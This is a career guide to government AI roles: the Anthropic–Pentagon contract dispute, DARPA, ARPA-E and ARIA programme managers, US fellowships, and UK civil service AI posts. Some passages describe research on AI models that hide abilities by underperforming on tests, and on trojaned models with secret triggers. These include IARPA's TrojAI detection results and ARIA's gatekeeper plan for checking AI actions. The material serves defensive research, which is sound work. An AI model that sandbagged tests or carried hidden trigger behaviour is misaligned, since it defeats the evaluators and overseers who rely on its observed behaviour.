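In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over who decides how the military may use a company's AI. Anthropic's contracts barred the Pentagon from using the Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company to remove both restrictions by 5:01 p.m. on 27 February or lose the work and face further penalties, according to ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*.

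Anthropic refused. In its February statement, it argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and said it had offered to do joint research with the department to improve them, but the department had not accepted. In a later statement, it accepted that operational decisions belong to the military and described its two exceptions as limits on broad kinds of use. Within a day of the deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified work.

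In March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. President Trump also ordered the whole government to stop using its products. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one designation and blocked the president's ban, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that her order left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

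On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously Hegseth's argument that an "overly constrained" model might shut down mid-operation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court probably will, because it has reversed similar rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

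The courts have disagreed about whether the government may punish a supplier for the terms it sets. Neither ruling requires the department to accept those terms, and the secretary makes the final decision within the law. A company can refuse to sell, but the department can then buy from a competitor. A supplier's limits therefore hold only if the department needs that supplier or its competitors insist on the same limits.

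That leaves officials below the secretary with a modest role drafting contract terms, testing systems and advising on what the law allows. On autonomous weapons, Anthropic's terms were stricter than the department's 2023 directive, and a policy official who preferred the company's position would have had to persuade Hegseth. Internal objections may become more important if companies complain less. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the September decision could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the department.

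### Should people worried about AI safety work here?

The Department of Defense's budget is one reason to work there. A small improvement in how the department tests AI could affect systems worth billions of dollars, and other buyers might copy its standards. However, very few of its staff control much money, and most of the budget pays for more capable systems, not safer ones. The budget is therefore a stronger reason to join for someone who would write test requirements into contracts than for someone who would maintain one application.

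People who work in these agencies may also learn about AI developments early. NSA staff can see some models before release, and analysts may know about a rival's progress long before the public does. Secrecy is a serious drawback, because someone who learns something alarming can't publish it or discuss it with most experts. They can still tell cleared colleagues, an inspector general or, through the proper channels, the congressional intelligence committees. This may be enough to change a decision inside government, but it is little use to someone who mainly wants to warn the public.

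The high stakes are another reason to take these jobs. If a model that sorts drone images mistakes an ambulance for an army truck, people can die, so an engineer who finds the fault in testing does clear good. But the same engineer also has to help with lawful operations they think unwise. Soldiers and civilians must both refuse clearly illegal orders, but that duty doesn't cover a legal weapon they believe the military should not build. Civilians can resign or ask for a transfer, while officers may have to serve for years before they can leave. A person with firm moral limits would do better to take a civilian post, and to decide before starting what would make them leave.

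The hardest objection to answer is that careful people speed up military use of AI. A commander will use a reliable targeting system more than an unreliable one, and rival countries may respond by speeding up work on their own. Defenders of the work reply that the department will adopt AI anyway and that it is better to have people there who notice when it fails. This reply is persuasive for routine software, which somebody else would otherwise write, but weaker for a rare specialist without whom a weapon would arrive years later. It also won't persuade anyone who thinks that helping to build weapons is wrong in itself.

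Much of the work is also less connected to weapons than people who raise this objection assume. Protecting a model from theft, or estimating how advanced a foreign laboratory is, does little directly to make killing easier. Testing falls between this work and weapons development, because a good test can stop a dangerous system from being used or give commanders the confidence to use a system. Applicants for a testing job can ask whether the testers have ever delayed a deployment, and what happened to those testers afterwards.

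## Fixed-term programme managers at research funding agencies

Unlike most defence department staff, programme managers at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays outside teams to do risky research for the armed forces, choose the problems they work on. They also choose whom to fund and can stop failing projects. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) puts DARPA's research budget at $3 billion a year and the number of managers at roughly 100, or about $30 million a year per manager.

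An official who handles grants at an ordinary research funder has much less say than a DARPA programme manager. Researchers propose their own topics, outside experts score the proposals, and the official mostly funds them in order of score until the money runs out. The winners then run their projects largely as they like. A DARPA manager may ask for outside opinions but doesn't have to follow them.

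Some of a programme manager's powers are formally only powers to recommend. A DARPA manager needs the director's approval to start a programme. At ARPA-E, the Energy Department's version of DARPA, managers by law recommend to the director which projects to fund and which to end, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). Staff told Goldstein and Kearney that in practice the director accepts the vast majority of funding recommendations (*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, 2024).

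### A programme from pitch to hand-over

Applicants for programme manager jobs at DARPA submit a preliminary proposal for a new programme with their résumé, according to DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?*. The proposal has to answer the eight questions in DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, which George Heilmeier, the agency's director from 1975 to 1977, devised for judging proposed programmes.

Suppose an applicant wants to find out whether AI models are hiding dangerous abilities during tests. The questions, in order, ask for:

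1. The aim, without jargon: catch models that underperform on purpose.
2. Current practice and its limits: testers set the model a task and assume that it tries.
3. What is new, and why it should work: look for signs of the hidden ability in the model's internal calculations.
4. Who cares: anyone deciding whether a model is safe to use on a military network.
5. The risks: the method may only catch models that researchers have deliberately trained to hide things.
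6. The cost: $40 million.
7. The time: four years.
8. The mid-term and final "exams": pick out the altered models among 100 small ones after two years, then do the same with much larger models.

The exams matter most later on, because they give the manager an agreed reason to stop a team that fails them.

Once in post, the manager talks to military users, brings scientists together to improve the idea, and pitches it to the office director and the head of DARPA. If they approve, DARPA publishes a call for proposals with specific technical targets. The manager picks the teams and sometimes forms them by introducing researchers who would not otherwise have worked together. DARPA can use ordinary grants and contracts or more flexible agreements called "other transactions", which let a manager commit millions of dollars quickly.

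The teams then report every quarter. A manager's freedom depends partly on who runs the agency, and managers have enforced milestones more strictly under some directors than others. Tony Tether, who took over DARPA in 2001, made more use of "go/no-go" reviews, which end a project that misses its target. The share of DARPA's money going to university researchers also halved under Tether.

DARPA doesn't operate weapons or networks, so a programme's results are used only if a military service or a company adopts them. Managers are therefore supposed to involve the services early. A common failure in this kind of research is a working prototype that nobody wants to buy.

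### Terms, budgets and pay

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is Britain's version of DARPA and calls its programme managers "programme directors". The budgets in the table are typical figures, and DARPA's is the 2018 average.

| Agency | Term | Money one manager directs |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA | Two years, extendable to four | About $30 million a year |
| ARPA-E | Three years, renewable | For example, $30 million shared among ten teams |
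| ARIA | Three years, with a possible two more | About £50 million per programme |

DARPA's terms used to be longer. In 2009 DARPA's *Join Us* advertised terms of four to six years, and six years is still the legal maximum. Even the agency's ordinary civil service jobs, in areas like finance and security, now start as terms of up to four years, although they can become permanent, according to DARPA's *Government Civilians*.

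DARPA can pay far more than most of the government. Under the U.S. Code's *Personnel management authority to attract experts in science, engineering*, its director can fill up to 140 posts without following the usual civil service rules on appointment and pay. Basic pay for these posts can reach 150 per cent of the vice president's. The Federal Register lists the vice president's official 2026 salary as $292,300, which would put the ceiling at about $438,000, more than twice the maximum salary at CAISSI. A pay freeze has kept the vice president's actual salary below the official rate, so the real ceiling may be lower.

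Until December 2024, only five DARPA posts could pay more than the vice president's salary. The change matters for AI because an engineer from a leading company might take a pay cut to $400,000 but not to $197,200. The $400,000 is a ceiling, however, and DARPA promises only "competitive compensation".

ARIA pays all its incoming directors the same amount but doesn't advertise the figure. Its 2026 recruitment round is open to foreigners, whom it can sponsor for a visa, but all appointees must pass national security vetting. DARPA takes only US citizens who can get a clearance. ARIA prizes urgency, but its hiring is slow. According to Fisher's *Become an ARIA Programme Director*, applications closed on 28 September 2026, finalists meet on 10 December, and the new directors start in May 2027.

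### Why the jobs are temporary

The main argument for short terms is that people take more risks when they have no career in the agency to protect. Someone who will leave after three years has less reason to avoid embarrassing failures, and more reason to try for a large success, than an official who expects to stay for thirty. A deadline also discourages managers from letting weak projects drag on. In *Term-limited by design*, ARIA adds that turnover brings in new ideas, and one of its directors explains that the job offered more creative freedom than running a start-up. Such people might never join the civil service if it meant staying for their whole career.

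The biggest drawback of fixed terms is that managers can leave before their projects finish. Azoulay and colleagues found that an ARPA-E manager can spend up to 18 months of a 36-month term designing a programme, and its projects then typically last three years. Even if the teams started work immediately, a manager who took the full 18 months would leave halfway through the projects unless the agency renewed the term. A successor would then inherit teams they did not choose and an idea they may not believe in. The problem could be worse at DARPA, where the first term is two years, although managers who arrive with a proposal save some time.

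Departing managers also take knowledge with them, such as why an earlier approach failed or which team exaggerates its results. They soon need another job, quite possibly at one of the universities or companies they have been funding. Conflict-of-interest law covers a manager who is already negotiating with an employer, and ARPA-E passes a proposal to another manager when the first has a conflict. Neither safeguard does much about a manager's general wish to stay on good terms with the field's largest employers, which in AI could be a handful of companies.

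Temporary managers are also not obviously more willing to end programmes or projects. A manager known for one programme has a strong interest in keeping it going. ARPA-E ended projects that missed major milestones much more often than it ended other projects, but overall it was more likely to extend a project's budget and schedule than to cut them.

### What happens when managers overrule reviewers

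ARPA-E is a good place to study managers' discretion because it collects outside reviews of every full proposal and then lets managers disregard them. Goldstein and Kearney used its internal records to compare what the agency funded with what it would have funded if it had strictly followed the review scores. They had scores for 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which ARPA-E selected 31 per cent.

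If the agency had funded the same number of proposals in each programme in order of average score, 55 per cent of the 165 funded projects that had finished by the end of 2015 would not have been funded. An extra point on the five-point scale still raised a proposal's chance of selection by about 19 percentage points, compared with 47 if average scores had alone decided selection.

Managers particularly liked proposals with at least one enthusiastic reviewer, even if another reviewer was hostile. A proposal scoring 5, 3 and 2 was more likely to be funded than one scoring 4, 3 and 3, although their averages were the same. Proposals whose reviewers used the word "creative" were also more likely to be selected.

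The low-scoring projects did about as well as the others on publications, patents and signs of commercial interest, such as private investment. This is decent evidence that managers were not wasting money on bad ideas, but much weaker evidence that they found better ones, since nobody knows what the rejected high-scoring proposals would have achieved. Managers also supervised the projects they picked, and could have helped their favourites succeed. Kearney invests through a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies, though the data came from the agency's own files.

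A few years is too short to judge an agency that hopes for rare, very large successes. Azoulay and colleagues make this point, and their paper is more an analysis of how the model works than a test of it. They argue that the model's parts depend on each other, so letting managers pick controversial projects makes sense only if they can also stop them. One finding they cite could count against the model. Biomedical scientists who were free to change direction published more high-impact papers than similar scientists on grants with fixed aims. They reply that DARPA moves that freedom from the researcher to the manager, so the model's success depends on hiring good managers.

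They also think the model suits only problems where the technology is young and the goal is something a manager can measure. AI safety easily meets the first condition but often fails the second.

### Programmes on AI and software assurance

DARPA's HACMS programme was important for this field, although it was not about AI. It aimed to protect military systems from hackers with software that engineers can mathematically prove correct. Kathleen Fisher, a DARPA manager from 2011 to 2014, describes in the Computing Research Association's *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021) how she conceived the programme, persuaded DARPA to fund it, chose the researchers and ran its first half. She then left, as the fixed-term model requires, and now runs ARIA.

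In 2019, Hava Siegelmann launched a DARPA programme called GARD to find defences against inputs designed to fool AI models, such as a sticker that makes a car misread a road sign. Bruce Draper later took over the programme, and its teams released open-source tools for testing such defences.

The same year, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI. Jeff Alstott was its first manager and Kristopher Reese its last. The programme looked for "trojans", hidden behaviours planted in a model that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. A trojaned camera system might recognise every vehicle correctly except those with a certain sticker.

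This was a goal a manager could measure. NIST and other test teams built collections of clean and trojaned models and kept some of them secret. Competing teams submitted detection software, and the testers ran it on the hidden models and posted the results on a public leaderboard. Work began in 2020, and IARPA extended it in 2022 to cover trojan removal and more kinds of AI. The total cost does not seem to be public.

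*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results. Two detection methods worked. One looks for statistical anomalies in a model's internal numbers, and is fast but weaker on large models. The other works backwards to reconstruct the trigger, which takes much more computing power but did better as models grew. Nobody found a way to remove a trojan and be certain it was gone.

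In a round on language models, the best four detectors perfectly separated clean models from trojaned ones whose triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When the testers tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results fell in the worst case to roughly the level of guessing. Detection had held up much better in an earlier round on question-answering models, but the weakness still matters because an attacker who can try a trigger many times doesn't need it to work every time.

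The programme also ended just as its subject was changing. It started with image recognition and never covered AI agents or models with more than about seven billion parameters, a small size by current standards. Reese and colleagues write that it feels as if TrojAI is "ending too soon", but that other programmes at DARPA and IARPA will continue the work.

In April 2026, IARPA released five new AI programmes under a plan to deliver technology to intelligence agencies faster (IARPA, 2026). ExecutiveGov reported that its director, Russell Miller, wants it to draw more on commercial products. These priorities probably make another five-year scientific project like TrojAI less likely. IARPA's parent, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, abruptly lost staff in June, so applicants should check that a post is still funded.

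ARIA's Safeguarded AI has changed course more sharply than TrojAI did. David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, proposed the programme, which now has £59 million. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could run systems such as energy grids with mathematical guarantees of safety. Dalrymple hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions.

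In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple stopped a funding round for a team that would train specialised AI models. General models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the same skills. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalls telling colleagues that the round would more likely than not fund nobody. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed during a call. The round's £18 million went to the programme's software tools instead.

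At an ordinary funder, the round would probably have gone ahead. Stopping it avoided spending a large sum on work that companies were about to do themselves, which is a clear success for the model. But it hurt applicants, some of whom had presumably spent weeks on proposals. ARIA later also dropped a planned call for demonstrations in physical systems, though projects already under way could finish.

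By May 2026 Dalrymple had become an adviser and Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme from the start, was its director. In her revised plan, set out in *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann accepts that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools that let AI agents write software and prove it correct, with cybersecurity as the main use. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it is spending £22 million on eight projects to test this approach, including one on code in millions of Android devices.

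The handover was unusually easy because the successor already knew the teams and the technology, but the new aim is narrower. Proving that a firewall has no flaws is useful, and a manager can measure it, but it would not show that the AI that wrote the firewall is safe. The programme ends in late 2027, which gives Ammann about a year to show that the tools work on software people use.

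## Fellowships and secondments that place people in government

Many people who work in a federal office for a year or two have a different employer, such as a nonprofit that pays them to be there or a university that lends them. An office can often take such a person without having a vacancy, and several of the programmes that arrange these placements accept people with no government experience. DARPA, by contrast, usually employs its programme managers itself for the few years they spend there.

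### Four kinds of placement

The terms of a placement depend mainly on who pays the person, who directs the work and what legal status the person has.

| Form | Who pays | Who directs the work | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow hired by an agency | The agency | The agency, or another office that borrows the fellow | Federal employee, usually for a fixed term |
| Fellow paid by an outside foundation | The foundation, usually through a nonprofit | The host office | Employee or grantee of the nonprofit |
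| Secondment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The home employer, the agency or both | The host office | Temporary federal appointee, or employee of the home employer on loan |
| Unpaid guest researcher | A home institution, or nobody | The researcher and a host scientist, by agreement | Not a federal employee |

The two middle rows overlap in practice. Federal law generally stops agencies from accepting free labour and forbids outsiders to pay officials for government work, so a nonprofit needs a legal exception to place a fellow in an agency. The usual one is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets agencies exchange staff with universities, state governments and some nonprofits for up to two years, extendable to four. A professor on secondment can return to a university post, but a fellow placed by a nonprofit under the same Act may have no job to return to, because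 the nonprofit exists to place people elsewhere.

Legal status also affects what a person can do. Someone on secondment can draft rules and speak for the agency in meetings much as an official would, and is subject to conflict-of-interest law. A guest researcher can run experiments and write papers with the staff but can't make decisions for the government. NIST's December 2025 notice, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, offered both guest researcher arrangements and ordinary federal jobs.

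### The main programmes

The table covers only executive branch placements, but the class sizes for Horizon and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) also include fellows sent elsewhere.

| Programme | Who can apply | Length | Pay | Class size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Fellowship | People with a doctorate or about three years' relevant work | One year, possibly renewed | $130,000, or at least $190,000 for senior fellows | 35 (2026) |
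| AAAS Science and Technology Policy Fellowships | US citizens with a science doctorate, or an engineering master's and three years' work | One year, often renewed | Stipend that depends on experience | More than 270 (2023) |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | Experienced technologists | One year, extendable | Federal salary | A few dozen at most in past years |
| US Digital Corps | Early-career technologists | Two years | Federal salary | 70 (2024) |
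| National Research Council associateships at NIST | Researchers, normally with a recent doctorate | Usually two years | Federal salary | Varies with the projects on offer |

Horizon's programme is the one most focused on AI. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists its terms for 2027. An ordinary fellow's pay falls between the starting salaries for GS-13 and GS-14 in Washington, and a senior fellow's is close to the federal maximum. Fellows also receive $17,000 in place of benefits. Horizon has a junior level for people with less experience, at $78,000 a year, but it sends them only to think tanks, so a new graduate can't use it to go straight into an agency.

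Horizon's fellowship process takes about ten months from application to first day, more than three times as long as the average federal hire. Applications closed on 30 August 2026, and Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November. Fellows train part-time and remotely from January to March, when they can keep their old jobs. They look for a host office in April and May and typically start in the summer. In July 2026 Horizon also advertised an AI Rapid Response Fellowship for people who already had the necessary expertise. Opportunity Desk describes it as full-time work on AI security in executive branch offices, starting as soon as possible.

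The Horizon Institute for Public Service, the nonprofit that runs the fellowship, says in a job notice that it has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, not counting the 35 it was training and placing in 2026. Horizon reports that nearly all its fellows find a host, which isn't very surprising, since the host gets a specialist without paying a salary. The call for applicants does not include an acceptance rate, which would be more useful to someone deciding whether to apply. Recent acceptance rates for the other programmes are also hard to find.

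The AAAS programme is much larger and about fifty years old. The figure of 270 comes from *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) and predates the federal staff cuts of 2025, so there may be fewer places now. AAAS seldom ties its fellowships to a single subject, so they suit a biologist or statistician who wants to try government but may not want to specialise in AI.

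The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the Presidential Innovation Fellows and the US Digital Corps. It employs the fellows and lends them to other agencies. 80,000 Hours names the Presidential Innovation Fellows as a way into White House offices, where jobs are otherwise among the hardest to get.

The Digital Corps may have ended. *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (Robles, 2026) reports that its largest class graduated in July 2026. This was probably the class of 2024, the most recent one when the Institute for Law & AI described the programme in early 2026. If no other class has started since, the programme has no fellows left, and early-career engineers would have to look to the Tech Force instead.

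Applicants for a National Research Council associateship, a program run by the National Academies, propose a research project and find a scientist in a government laboratory to supervise it. At CAISI, only the applied systems team lists the associateship. NIST says the team's work includes checking whether AI benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, so the associateship may suit a statistician or social scientist better than someone who wants to attack models.

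### Why half the Presidential Management Fellows found no post

The Presidential Management Fellows programme recruited people with new graduate degrees for government careers from 1977 until President Trump ended it in February 2025. In its last ten years, on average, half its finalists did not get a federal job, according to the Institute for Law & AI. At that rate, more than 400 of the 825 finalists the Office of Personnel Management chose for the class of 2024 would not have got one.

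The main flaw was that finalists were not guaranteed a job. OPM tested applicants and chose the finalists, but agencies decided whether to interview any of them. An agency that hired a finalist had to pay OPM $8,000 on top of the salary. This is only about 8 per cent of a GS-12 official's starting pay in Washington, but a manager could avoid it by hiring a similar graduate through an ordinary job notice.

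Agencies also took so long to hire that some finalists probably accepted other work while they waited. The half who were not hired therefore includes people who gave up on the government as well as people no agency wanted. Finalists with the best offers elsewhere had the least reason to wait, so the delay may also have made the remaining finalists less attractive to agencies.

The Digital Corps avoided much of this because GSA paired fellows with agencies based on both sides' preferences, then hired the fellows itself. This is much easier for 70 people than for 825, but the Institute for Law & AI suggests that a larger programme could borrow the system that assigns new American doctors to hospitals, in which applicants and employers rank each other and a central body matches them. Horizon solves the problem by not requiring hosts to pay the fellow. The Tech Force, which leaves selection and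 pay to the agencies, is closer to the old design. Before applying to any programme, candidates may want to ask whether selection guarantees a funded place.

### What the alumni figures measure

Horizon reports in its recruitment material that over 90 per cent of its alumni have moved into full-time roles in policy and government. "Policy" presumably includes think tanks, so it's unclear how many alumni became officials. The figure also has no comparison group. People willing to leave their jobs for a year in Washington are already keen on policy work, and Horizon picks those it thinks most promising, so many of them would have found a policy job anyway.

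TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices. Its founder, Travis Moore, told Bordelon that two-thirds of its fellows would like to stay in Congress and just under a third are able to. A permanent post is therefore hard to find even for people who have done the work for a year. These figures do not show how much the fellowship improved their chances, though.

To measure a fellowship's effect on careers, a programme could score its applicants, set a cut-off, and later compare the people just above it with those just below. The two groups would be almost equally strong, so a large difference in their careers would probably come from the fellowship. Suppose that five years later, 18 of the 20 lowest-scoring fellows had policy jobs, compared with 12 of the 20 highest-scoring people who were turned down. The fellowship would appear to have raised the chance of a policy job from 60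 to 90 per cent. With so few people, though, the true increase could plausibly be from about 5 to 55 percentage points. Combining five classes with the same results would narrow the range to roughly 20 to 40 points.

This would be hard at Horizon, which uses written answers, interviews, references and a paid work test, and may not reduce them to one score. Some rejected applicants would join other fellowships, which would make Horizon's effect look smaller. The result would also apply only to borderline applicants, and the strongest might gain less because they have other ways into government. A lottery for the last few places would give a more reliable comparison, if applicants would accept it. AAAS could get an answer much sooner because it has far more fellows. No programme seems to have published a study of either kind.

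### The dispute over privately funded fellows

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation into Horizon and its main funder, Open Philanthropy. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna provide most of Open Philanthropy's money. In 2022 the foundation set aside nearly $3 million for what became Horizon's first cohort. By the time the article appeared, Horizon fellows had worked in the departments of defence, homeland security and state, and for senators drafting AI legislation.

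Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, also had close ties to AI companies. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, one of the foundation's officers sat on the company's board, and the foundation's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. The foundation was aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of the movement's members fear that AI could wipe out humanity.

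Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that this focus would distract lawmakers from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation. She also thought a licensing regime, which some people in the network favoured, would protect the largest companies from competition. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to fellows working on any issue where their funder had a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman, complained that the arrangement hid where the money came from. He compared it to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy staff through a foundation that looked independent.

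Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risks or direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. It also argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies and help smaller ones. Several of the offices that hosted fellows said that their own members and staff set policy.

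The claim that the fellowship served Anthropic's or OpenAI's commercial interests is fairly weak. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from the Anthropic investment to philanthropy, and one of Anthropic's founders had publicly opposed licensing that summer. Politico did not identify any decision that a fellow changed to benefit a company.

The complaint about influence is stronger, because a funder can shape policy without giving fellows any instructions. If it pays for AI and biosecurity specialists but not for experts on labour law, offices will find it easier to work on AI and biosecurity. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy also said the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It welcomed ideological diversity in the same document and did not require a particular worldview, but the quoted wording makes the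 denial of screening less convincing for the earliest fellows.

Fortune (2023) described the network as "covertly wielding influence", which is only partly fair. Horizon listed its fellows and their placements on its website, where Politico found many of them. The money was harder to trace, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share still came from Open Philanthropy. Publishing every donor and amount would largely meet Skaggs's objection, but it would not satisfy Stretton, who objects to the funding even when it is public. This kind of influence would also remain cheap for donors. At the 2027 rates, 35 ordinary fellows would cost about $5 million a year in pay and benefits, which one rich donor could easily cover.

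That December, Bordelon reported that AI companies were helping pay for congressional staff too. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia provided about 35 per cent of the money for six new AAAS fellows working on AI in the Senate, and Horizon added $150,000. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI, had proposed the scheme to AAAS over dinner. AAAS said the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where they worked. But the companies sold products that the Senate was thinking of regulating, so their conflict of interest was more direct than Open Philanthropy's.

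Defenders of outside funding mostly argue that the government has not paid for enough experts of its own. Zwetsloot said he hoped such fellowships would one day be unnecessary. Their argument is a good reason to accept fellows for now, but Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed out that fellows usually leave within a year or two and take their knowledge with them.

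By 2026 effective altruism was being criticized from other directions, both for wanting to restrain the AI industry too much and for being unwilling to restrain it enough. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September senior Trump officials attacked the movement for spreading fear about AI, and that the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Two months later Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI.

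The Horizon Institute for Public Service was still recruiting for the executive branch that summer, and listed the White House and the Department of War among its past placements. But a connection that helps someone get a government job under one set of officials can become a liability under the next, as Collin Burns's time at Anthropic did at CAISI. Applicants would be wise to ask Horizon who its current donors are, because a future government employer may ask them about this.

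## Government AI careers in the United Kingdom

In Britain, a new prime minister changes the politicians who run each department but leaves nearly all the officials in place. The Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham’s government formation* reports that when Burnham took office in July 2026, he replaced all eight ministers in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government. Oliver Ilott, the civil servant in charge of AI under the previous prime minister, stayed on. In August he was appointed to lead Burnham's new AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

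### Ministers, officials and special advisers

British ministers nearly always sit in Parliament, as elected MPs or as members of the House of Lords. A prime minister can make an outside expert a minister by appointing them to the Lords. Patrick Vallance was the government's chief scientific adviser, an official's post, from 2018 to 2023. He later became science minister as Lord Vallance, and now chairs the AI Taskforce.

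About half a million career civil servants work under the ministers. By law, departments must normally hire them on merit after fair and open competition. The Civil Service Code requires integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. Impartiality means serving the current government as well as possible while remaining someone a government of another party could trust. An official who thinks the government should regulate AI companies more strictly can argue for this in a memo to the minister. If the minister disagrees, the official has to help carry out the minister's policy and can't attack it in a newspaper. Senior officials also have to stay out of national party politics.

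Ministers can't simply dismiss officials, who can claim unfair dismissal like other British employees. The most senior officials have less protection. The prime minister has to approve the appointment of a permanent secretary, the official who heads a department, as he or she did for the business department in September (Cabinet Office's *Cat Little Appointed as New Permanent Secretary* (2026)). In 2022 Liz Truss's government removed the Treasury's permanent secretary, Tom Scholar, within days of taking office.

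Britain's political appointees are called special advisers. Ministers choose them, with the prime minister's approval, and their jobs end when the minister leaves. There are only 100 to 150 of them. They can speak for the minister and comment on officials' drafts, but the law bars them from approving spending, managing career officials or using the government's legal powers.

Some AI advisers have outlasted the politicians they advised. Jade Leung left OpenAI in 2023 to become chief technology officer of what is now UK AISI, according to Markson's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*. Leung joined under a Conservative government, also became Keir Starmer's AI adviser in 2025, and kept both jobs when Burnham took over. Henry de Zoete, who advised the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak on AI, is now one of UK AISI's two directors under Labour. Such a career seems unlikely in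 Washington, where the White House forced out CAISI's director over a previous job at Anthropic.

### The grades

Civil servants use grades as shorthand for seniority. Each department sets its own pay for grades below the senior civil service (SCS), so two people in the same grade can earn different amounts.

| Grade | Typical work in an AI team |
|---|---|
| Executive officer (EO) | Gathers information, organises meetings and answers letters |
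| Higher and senior executive officer (HEO, SEO) | Researches and drafts parts of a policy, or runs a small project |
| Grade 7 | Leads on one policy and briefs ministers on it |
| Grade 6 | Leads several teams or a large project |
| Deputy director (SCS 1) | Runs a unit |
| Director (SCS 2) | Runs a group of units |
| Director general (SCS 3) | Runs a major part of a department |
| Permanent secretary | Heads the department |

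Ilott's rise through these grades owed little to technical training. According to the official biography *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, Ilott was a think-tank researcher, then worked on Brexit, Covid strategy and domestic affairs for the prime minister before becoming UK AISI's founding director. UK AISI's other director, Nate Burnikell, worked on supply chains, Covid and housing for Ukrainian refugees (*Nate Burnikell*). Generalists who are good at urgent government projects can reach the top of AI policy in Britain, although the institute's research leaders are specialists.

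### Where the AI jobs are after July 2026

Until July, most of these jobs were in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak created in 2023. Burnham abolished the department and moved AI policy closer to his office. The table is based on the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*.

| Work | Before July 2026 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy and UK AISI | DSIT | Cabinet Office, in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet |
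| Spreading the use of AI across the public sector | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| Government Digital Service | DSIT | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |
| Science and innovation | DSIT | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
| Investment Security Unit | Cabinet Office | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |

The Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet includes Number 10 (the prime minister's own staff) and the AI Taskforce, whose officials write the government's AI strategy and try to get departments to carry it out. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), Vallance reports to the prime minister, while the taskforce reports to the head of the civil service and to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who attends Cabinet. Several senior people may therefore want different things from the taskforce's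 staff.

The Incubator for AI is a better fit for engineers who want to build things. It makes software for the public sector, such as a tool that sorts thousands of replies to a public consultation by theme. The incubator is part of the Government Digital Service, so it is now in a different department from the officials responsible for AI adoption.

In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government objects to the reorganisation partly because of that separation. She also points out that the Government Digital Service struggled to change other departments when it was in the Cabinet Office, so being near the prime minister may not help much. A reorganisation can cost hundreds of millions of pounds in new computer systems, harmonised salaries and lost working time. Her criticism is persuasive on digital services but weaker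 on AI security, where decisions can be urgent and may involve the intelligence agencies, so direct access to the prime minister seems more valuable.

Officials in the lesser-known Investment Security Unit examine takeovers that might threaten national security, including takeovers of British AI companies, and a minister can block a deal on their advice. Other enforcement jobs are at regulators such as Ofcom, which covers online safety, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which covers personal data.

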